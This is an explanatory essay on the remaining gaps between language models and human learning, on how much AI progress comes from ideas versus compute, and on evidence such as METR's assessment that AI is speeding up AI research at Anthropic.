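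The other reply is that inefficiency doesn't matter if compute is plentiful. A person's 10,000 hours of practice benefit only that person, whereas a company can copy what a model has learned to every running instance, so even a million attempts at a task may cost little per use. This works well when attempts are cheap and a program can check them, but badly when each example takes a clinical trial or a year of running a business, because more chips don't produce more such examples.

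Sutskever himself raised the possibility that human neurons do more computation than people assume, which would favour scaling. If so, some of our efficiency with data may come from using a lot of computation on each example, and larger models might acquire that efficiency too.

Models had improved greatly at almost everything by late 2026, but they had not necessarily become quick learners. In his November video *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) names the speed at which people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the key differences between them and current AI. His view carries weight here because he expects superintelligence by 2030 and has no reason to exaggerate the gap. Researchers could turn his example into a useful test by counting the hours of play that a system of any design needs to master an unfamiliar game.

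### Learning on the job

The second objection is that current models don't learn continually. An employee is usually much better at a job after six months than on the first day, whereas a released model starts each new task with the abilities it had at release. Patel has argued since 2025 that this limitation, not a lack of knowledge, keeps models from taking over most office work. In the November video, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

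As substitutes, developers can put more material in the context (the text the model processes as it responds), let the model keep notes in files, or train it further on records of its work. Only further training changes the model's parameters, and it changes them for everyone who uses the new version.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much models can do with context and notes. Its agents wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each, which is roughly the length of a hundred novels. No agent needed to keep all that text in its context. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, and staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The system therefore accumulated knowledge over 88 hours, although no agent changed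 its own parameters.

OpenAI also replaced the model during those few days with a further trained version from a training run already under way. OpenAI does not attribute the new version's improvement to anything the agents had learned. The episode shows how quickly a company can put a better model to work on an unfinished task, but it isn't an example of a model learning from that task.

Mathematics also suits notes unusually well, because mathematicians can write down everything that matters in a proof. Much of what an employee learns is harder to put into words. A video editor gets a sense of what a particular client finds funny or slow, but might be unable to state it as a rule. Notes can record the client's corrections, and a longer context can hold more examples of finished videos. Whether a model can apply them as well as an experienced editor depends on how well it generalises from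 few examples, so the second objection rests partly on the first.

Further training could in principle give a model such skills. But someone has to select the records and decide what counts as success. Training on new material can also damage what a network learned earlier, so companies test each new version before releasing it. Frequent releases can shorten the delay between an experience and its effect on the model from a year to perhaps weeks. For general skills, that may be almost as good as continual learning. It helps less with one client's habits, since a company is unlikely to retrain its main model for each client.

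Patel pointed out to Sutskever that if developers solved the problem, copies of a model could learn different jobs across the economy and combine what they had learned, which people can't do. Such a model might become superintelligent in practice even without further improvement in its learning algorithm. Sutskever agreed that broad use of fast learners would probably bring rapid economic growth, though he found its speed hard to predict. A workaround that works for proofs may therefore fall well short of what Sutskever wants.

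### A model of the world

Another objection is that language models learn which words tend to follow which, but not what the words describe. A person who knows a city can find a way around a closed road because they have something like a map in their head. Researchers call such an internal picture of the state of things, and of how actions change it, a world model. If a language model has learned only typical sequences of words, it should fail in unusual situations.

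In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a world model can arise from prediction alone. They trained a small transformer on about 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Each game was written as a list of moves, and the model never saw a board or the rules. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

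A model might manage this by memorising common sequences, so the researchers looked inside it. They trained a second, much smaller network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and it got almost every square right. Then they changed that activity as if a disc had been turned over, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that the model used its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

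Keyon Vafa and colleagues later got a much less encouraging result when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes between points in New York City. The models learned to give valid directions almost every time. But the researchers reconstructed the street map that these directions implied, and it contained streets that don't exist and physically impossible connections. When they forced a model trained on the shortest routes to take an unexpected turn at 1% of steps, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

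The two experiments are compatible. The Othello result shows that learning to predict the next item in a sequence can produce a world model, so critics can't rule it out on principle, but the New York result shows that even near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee one. A model has to track all 64 squares of an Othello board to know which moves are legal, whereas it can give good directions for most trips in a city with thousands of junctions by learning many routes separately.

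The training data also made a difference. The Othello model learned from random legal games, which include many odd positions, and a version of the New York model trained on random routes handled forced detours much better. More varied data is an incremental fix, although none of the New York models learned a fully coherent map. Both studies used small models, each trained on a single task. Current language models are trained on street maps, travel guides and traffic reports, which might help them form a better map or might only give them more ways to answer without one.

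Tools make the objection matter less in practice. A language model that can call a route planner doesn't need to store an accurate map in its parameters. But it still has to notice when a plan has gone wrong, and planners exist only for situations that somebody has already modelled. Transformer reports that frontier models are improving at long, multi-step tasks but often remain unreliable. Advocates of world models suspect that this is because the models have a poor grasp of cause and effect. That is plausible, but small errors that accumulate over many steps would have the same result.

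Training on video instead of text does not remove the problem by itself either. World Labs, which builds such models, admits that the worlds they generate can look flawless from above but fail when someone tries to drive through them.

### New ideas

The boldest of the four objections is that language models can only recombine what they have read. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net. More data and parameters make the mesh finer, he told the publication Transformer, but small holes will always remain. Cao thinks the human mind keeps revising its graph of concepts, and that this may be how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A trained model has fixed parameters, so in his view it can rearrange its concepts but can't add to them.

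Originality is hard to test, since people also build new ideas out of old ones. Cao's company says its system, which combines a language model with symbolic reasoning, suggested a strong, light and flexible material with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task and got a result that looked similar to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so neither result proves much about originality.

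Mathematics is a better test because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. Computers can also check a proof line by line if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Three results from autumn 2026 are especially useful: the Navier–Stokes solution and the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture.

The Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model that had been in training since late August. OpenAI calls it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and does not present it as a specialised mathematics program. Its agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's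 researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result to work from.

The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster until its speed grows without limit. Several terms in the equations also become enormous, and the difficulty was making them cancel precisely enough to keep the force on the fluid smooth. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result the most important proof by an AI model to date, by a significant margin.

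OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share is about $6.5 million, which is a lot for one proof but little compared with the billions that OpenAI spends on research each year.

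A dispute over credit makes it harder to judge how original the proof is. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and made heavy use of OpenAI's tools. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely and points out that the proofs differ significantly. Even if nothing leaked, OpenAI may have learned from the rumours that such problems were within reach.

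The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found together with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day.

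Alpöge set the task and guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a mathematician and a language model can do together than of what the model would have done alone.

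Claude had attempted the hypothesis in August with much less help. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it failed, but raised a known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic described this result as an unintended by-product of the original request. Its *How the one-half result was found* describes a step that bears directly on Cao's claim. Another instance of Claude had told an agent to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. It worked for about three and a half hours without internet access.

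OpenAI also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how long a wave can stay sharply focused. Human mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the AI proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's models produced the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The key was constructing a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI published much less about the scale of this effort than about Navier–Stokes, so it is unclear whether the proof needed thousands of agents or a few.

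These results largely refute the claim that models can't produce anything new. The vortex and the auxiliary equation are mathematical constructions that solved problems people had failed to solve for decades. Critics can still say that the models built them from known techniques. But if recombining known techniques is enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, we learn very little about the limits of recombination by calling it "only" recombination.

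These results do not answer a more careful version of the objection. In an interview before they appeared, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, described two ways someone might prove the Riemann hypothesis (Patel, *AI and the future of math*). The proof might connect two existing fields. The physicist Freeman Dyson once saw a formula found by the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and recognised it from his own work on atomic nuclei. A model trained on both fields should be good at spotting such links. Or the proof might need a new theory, which Sanderson compared to building a mountain. He thought an AI that could develop one would be so intelligent that it would surely affect much more than mathematics.

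Nobody can yet tell whether the proof Claude and Alpöge found uses a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need one or the other. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". That length might hide a powerful new idea, or it might come from an enormous number of routine steps that no person would have had the patience to complete.

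### Proving theorems and asking questions

Humans had posed all three problems. Two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result, Ord had argued that who poses the problems matters a great deal. According to his *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, automating proof would leave two more important activities: finding good questions and opening new fields.

Ord begins by noting that more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Being able to judge whether a question is interesting wouldn't help enough, because the machine would not have time to look at them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

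Ord also measures how much of a theorem is already in the question. If a theorem takes 1,000 bits to state, the corresponding yes-or-no question contains 999 of them, and the answer adds only one. This helps show that questions carry information, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to answer. Mathematicians have been trying to determine the one remaining bit of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

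Ord considers new fields even more valuable because they let people ask questions that nobody could state before. Probability theory gave mathematicians words for chance, expectation and independence, and nothing prevented the Greeks from inventing it. Ord thinks someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody had those ideas for another two thousand years.

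Training a model for such work is difficult with present methods because reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody has a program that can score a definition or a conjecture for its importance. Patel and Sanderson discussed an example from algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and a few years later Évariste Galois approached the same question in a way that led to group theory, the study of symmetry. A proof checker cannot identify which approach will lead to a new field. The French academy rejected Galois's papers, which were unclear and incomplete, and mathematicians took about a century to appreciate his ideas fully.

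Patel (2026) concedes that AI has made most of its progress in the easily checked parts of mathematics. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's point, writing that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions". If models can do this without that ability, perhaps they can do much else without it, particularly AI research, where he thinks well-defined problems matter more than new theory.

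Ord is right that solving a famous problem doesn't prove that an AI can find the next one. Patel accepts this but disputes its importance, so the two don't really contradict each other. Patel is also right that many people would once have expected the two abilities to arrive together, and that an AI without the second can still be very powerful. Ord claimed only that there was "very little evidence either way" about whether models can ask good questions, and he allowed that they might learn to do so very soon.

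The evidence since then suggests that the two activities are harder to separate than Ord's essay implies. Proving a long theorem requires asking many smaller questions, such as which special case to try or which intermediate result would help. Claude's agent did this in August when it abandoned its assigned idea and found another use for the same object. The agents at OpenAI must have made many such choices too, but they have not shown that they can choose a subject worth studying for years. In the Navier–Stokes effort, people picked the list of problems, recognized what the result on fluids without viscosity implied, and decided what the agents should work on.

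OpenAI itself distinguishes between having a proof and understanding it. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing result, calls the AI-written manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups that would make sense of them. For now, people still do much of the work of finding out what the proofs mean and what to ask next.

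### Which gaps have narrowed

Models have clearly come closest to closing the fourth gap, at least for problems that someone else has stated precisely. This progress came from language models, reinforcement learning and large numbers of agents, which is strong evidence that steady improvement is enough for such problems. It is still an open question whether models can choose important problems or found new fields.

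The evidence on world models is mixed. Training a model to predict can produce a world model, and more varied training data seems to help, but the clearest experiments used small models and provide little evidence about the best systems of 2026. Developers have found good workarounds for the lack of continual learning when the knowledge fits in notes, but a released model's parameters generally stay fixed.

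The critics' case has held up best on sample efficiency. The proofs and higher benchmark scores don't show that models now need fewer examples to learn something unfamiliar, and a company can get both by giving its models more practice. A model that learned a new video game as quickly as a person, without special training for it, would be much better evidence that the gap is closing.

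## How much progress comes from ideas and how much from computing power

Closing the remaining gaps will take new ideas, more compute or both, and the two are hard to separate. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and a good idea lets a developer get more from every chip it buys afterwards. Because each affects what the other contributes, developers can estimate how much progress additional compute would bring, but not what share of total progress came from compute.

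### Measuring algorithmic progress

If a model needed nine units of compute to reach a certain score in 2022 and a newer model needed one unit to reach the same score in 2024, algorithmic progress was ninefold over two years, or threefold per year.

The simplest way to estimate this rate is to plot the models that reached a given level and draw a line through them. Usually few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million times in a year.

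In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used statistics to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute a model needs. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and multiplied each model's parameters and training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date, so that a billion parameters count for more in a 2020 model than in a 2015 one. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and fitted their preferred one to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months for the halving time. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

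This formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the estimate, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Gains that appear only at scale

Over the whole period, the estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They ran ablations on a small transformer, removing one component at a time and measuring how much worse the model got. Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, improved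 it by a factor of only 7.9.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the large training runs of 2023 suggested that an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early transformer. Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's multiplied that gain by 3.7, and all the other changes in the reconstruction multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

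The exact figures are highly uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the projection spans about five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in either slope would greatly change the result. The team also had to take estimates of some contributions from other studies and did not examine reinforcement learning.

Even so, the work shows that measured algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers trained the same transformer design every year with more compute, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM would occur although nobody had invented anything. A fast historical rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show that researchers were finding good ideas at that rate.

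Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes, but these experiments suggest otherwise. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend more on new architectures than on refinements. That would favour fundamental research, but most of the transformer's advantage appeared only because companies kept paying for larger training runs. The second-largest gain, from the Chinchilla rule, was also incremental rather than a new architecture.

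### Revised estimates in 2026

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments on the quality of training text, which Gundlach's team did not. They combined model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from the same years, trained small models on the combinations and gave them ten fairly easy tests. At their largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, the newest text improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Using both improved it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

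The 2019 collection held web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers used a trained filter to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. This change is incremental by almost any definition, so the result favours the view that steady improvement is enough.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work keeps training stable, or fast enough to be practical, as models and clusters grow, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. They also suspect that large models need less careful filtering of their training text than small ones, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. There is also a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed stock of text.

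Ho's own estimate has gone up. In the 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho makes a rough guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Ho doubts that new algorithms can explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the later one about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Ho mainly credits better data and gains that depend on scale. Some of the gain from better data comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation cut the compute needed to train one early model, DistilBERT, to 3% of what the larger model had needed. But estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute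 used to train the larger model.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, projected to large runs | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Model designs and text, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

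Whether ideas or compute contributed more depends on which estimate of efficiency gains is used. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a 2.1-fold yearly efficiency gain would give better methods about 35% of the credit on a logarithmic scale, and a tenfold gain would give them 62%. Even a perfect measurement could not fully divide the credit, because some gains need both a new design and a huge training run.

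Comparing individual models avoids some of these difficulties. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to which company made them. One company may have better data or engineering, for example. The paper identifies scaling as the dominant driver of performance at the frontier, so a company with valuable secrets but few chips would probably still fall behind.

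### What small laboratories may miss

If an idea helps only at scale, a laboratory that can't afford large runs may test it, see little benefit and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues say some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Reasoning may be one such case. Ho thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same idea became very important a few years later.

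It is also common to overrate an idea because it works in small experiments. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small laboratory can therefore spend years on an idea that a large company could have ruled out with one expensive run.

The two largest gains in Gundlach's reconstruction differ in how visible they were at small scale. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in small experiments, so a small laboratory would have noticed it but underestimated how much it would eventually matter. The Chinchilla rule made almost no difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, so a small laboratory could easily have missed it, as OpenAI did.

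A partial remedy, which Gundlach's team used, is to train both methods at several small sizes instead of one and see whether the gap between them widens. This costs far less than a large run. It fails when a benefit appears only above some threshold, or when something breaks at a size nobody has tried.

### What research compute pays for

Companies spend less than half of their research compute on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for Epoch AI. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending so they could sell shares in Hong Kong.

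| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, the total comes from the disclosures, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of operations in each run by the estimated speed of its chips to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly price. For example, a run of 10^24 operations on chips working at a quarter of their peak speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Because neither the efficiency nor the price is public, they assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The highest cost estimate for a given run is therefore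 almost five times the lowest.

MiniMax's share is also uncertain because its video generator, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares.

The OpenAI figures come from journalists' descriptions of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the rest of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run took 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying all the low figures gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The run would therefore account for 3% to 24% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, with most of the money going to other work.

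These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix errors or prepare the next run.

Records from more open developers suggest that companies do not devote most of their compute to the kind of research at issue in this disagreement, although the table could be read that way. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 82.2% of them, a share similar to that at the three companies. This work consisted of tests of different settings and data mixtures, ablations, and failed runs. In the stage that covered later training on selected data, development took 97.5%. Nearly all of this work is incremental improvement by the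 definition used here.

Work on a less familiar design takes even more experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of Moshi, a model for spoken conversation that the French laboratory Kyutai built in nine months. Building its fairly standard text model took in total about 6.5 times as much compute as that model's final run. For the main speech model, which was much more original, the ratio was about 40. Debugging and failed runs used almost 14% of the compute in the logs, which cover 3,534 runs and leave out the text model. Moshi is only one project, but it suggests that a company that wants a new design should expect to run many more experiments per released model.

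Companies can save some of this cost by learning from competitors. That may be why MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, although Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others evidently doesn't replace their own testing.

### A formula for labour and compute

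Better methods have so far required rapidly growing resources. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that leading developers' staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year. Efficiency also improved about threefold a year, by the older estimate of algorithmic progress. A company that froze its research budget could not count on progress continuing at the same pace.

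Ryan Greenblatt offers a simple formula for what each resource contributes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), where it serves to interpret a claim about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff:

Speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Greenblatt guesses that the exponent is 0.55 for labour, meaning how fast the researchers work, and 0.45 for compute. If everybody worked three times as fast with the same chips, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). Tripling only the compute would make it about 1.6 times as fast (3^0.45). Tripling both would make it exactly 3 times as fast, because the exponents add up to one.

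Tripling the number of employees would help less than making each of them three times as fast, because people working side by side have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. The formula gives only the speed of progress at one moment and leaves out the possibility that good ideas become harder to find. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power plausible, as well as the reverse, so tripling labour alone might make progress 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast.

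Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If algorithmic progress alone becomes 1.8 times as fast, overall AI progress becomes about 1.55 times as fast.

### If compute can't be replaced

In Greenblatt's formula, labour can make up for missing compute without limit, so enough brilliant researchers could achieve any rate of progress on the same chips. This may be wrong, because compute could limit research as a single oven limits a restaurant. Extra cooks speed up the work until the oven is always full, and after that they add nothing.

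Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits how much progress extra labour can produce. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The table uses that value, with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and no change in compute.

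| Increase in labour | Progress by Greenblatt's formula | Progress with an elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 30 times | 6.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 times |

For a company deciding whether to hire a few more researchers, the two versions are practically the same. They differ noticeably only for enormous increases in labour, which no company could get by hiring people but might get from AI systems. Greenblatt proposes the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

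Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have moved their budgets strongly towards compute, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute very well.

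Whitfill and Wu then tested a different assumption, that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the newest models rather than compute as such. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies paid for the experiments anyway, which suggests that they had no good substitute. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

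The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the researchers assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. But at the Allen Institute, the share of compute that went to development rose from about 50% to 82% between two generations of models. If the leading companies had a similar shift, both estimates could be wrong.

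Paino's remark about ideas that fail at large scale supports the pessimistic version. But researchers who can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of its size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one large run. If they keep getting better at such predictions, computing power will limit progress less, even without new chips. Choosing experiments better would also help.

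Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on how well labour and compute substitute for each other inconclusive, and suggest how companies could improve it. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, which would be expensive. Or they could simply ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

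## AI systems that do AI research

If current language models can do AI research, a company can accept that they will never learn as people do and still spend its money on improving them, because a better language model might find its own replacement. When only people could do this research, a company that needed a new discovery had good reason to move them from other work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested using AI to help look for a new architecture.

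The two camps then have to argue about what kinds of research language models can do. Several companies have begun to measure this, which is easier than measuring what the models might one day learn.

### Patel's argument

Patel's November 2026 essay sets out the case at length. It begins with mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel attributes this to the models' enormous persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, in a subject where a program can check the answer.

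The next step in the argument is that trying thousands of unglamorous variations would be worth far more in AI research than proving thousands of minor conjectures is in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it can use one without knowing why it works. Patel points out that the past decade and a half of deep learning didn't require much new theory.

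Such a search might also produce major discoveries. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Researchers had used attention, a way for a network to pass information directly between distant parts of a text, in translation systems since 2014. But they had added it to networks that read one word at a time. The transformer's inventors kept attention, dropped the word-by-word reading and added other parts that were mostly known already. If a fundamental discovery can be a new combination of old parts, an AI system that tries many combinations might find the next one.

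The last step in the argument is that improvements in learning methods spread beyond the tasks researchers test them on. In his video answering critics, Patel noted that the transformer was built for translation but also works well for generating images, and that researchers debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. He therefore expects AI that is good only at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so to lead quickly to AI that is good at everything else.

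The comparison with mathematics is weakest on checking results. Lean can check whether a proof is correct with little computation, whereas checking a training recipe requires training a model, and a small test may be misleading. An automated search that used only small models could have missed the Chinchilla rule as easily as a small laboratory could.

The transformer example also relies on hindsight. Someone with thirty known techniques can combine them in more than a billion ways, and in 2015 nobody knew which combination would matter. An AI system that tried them at random would run out of computing power. So the argument works only if models can also choose good experiments, which is a different skill from running them quickly.

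### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

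METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's models are also near the maximum score on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

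Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. This is compatible with the suggestion in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic sped up then because it had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

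Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because it is an expert judgement based on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. There is no particular reason to suspect the guess, and METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

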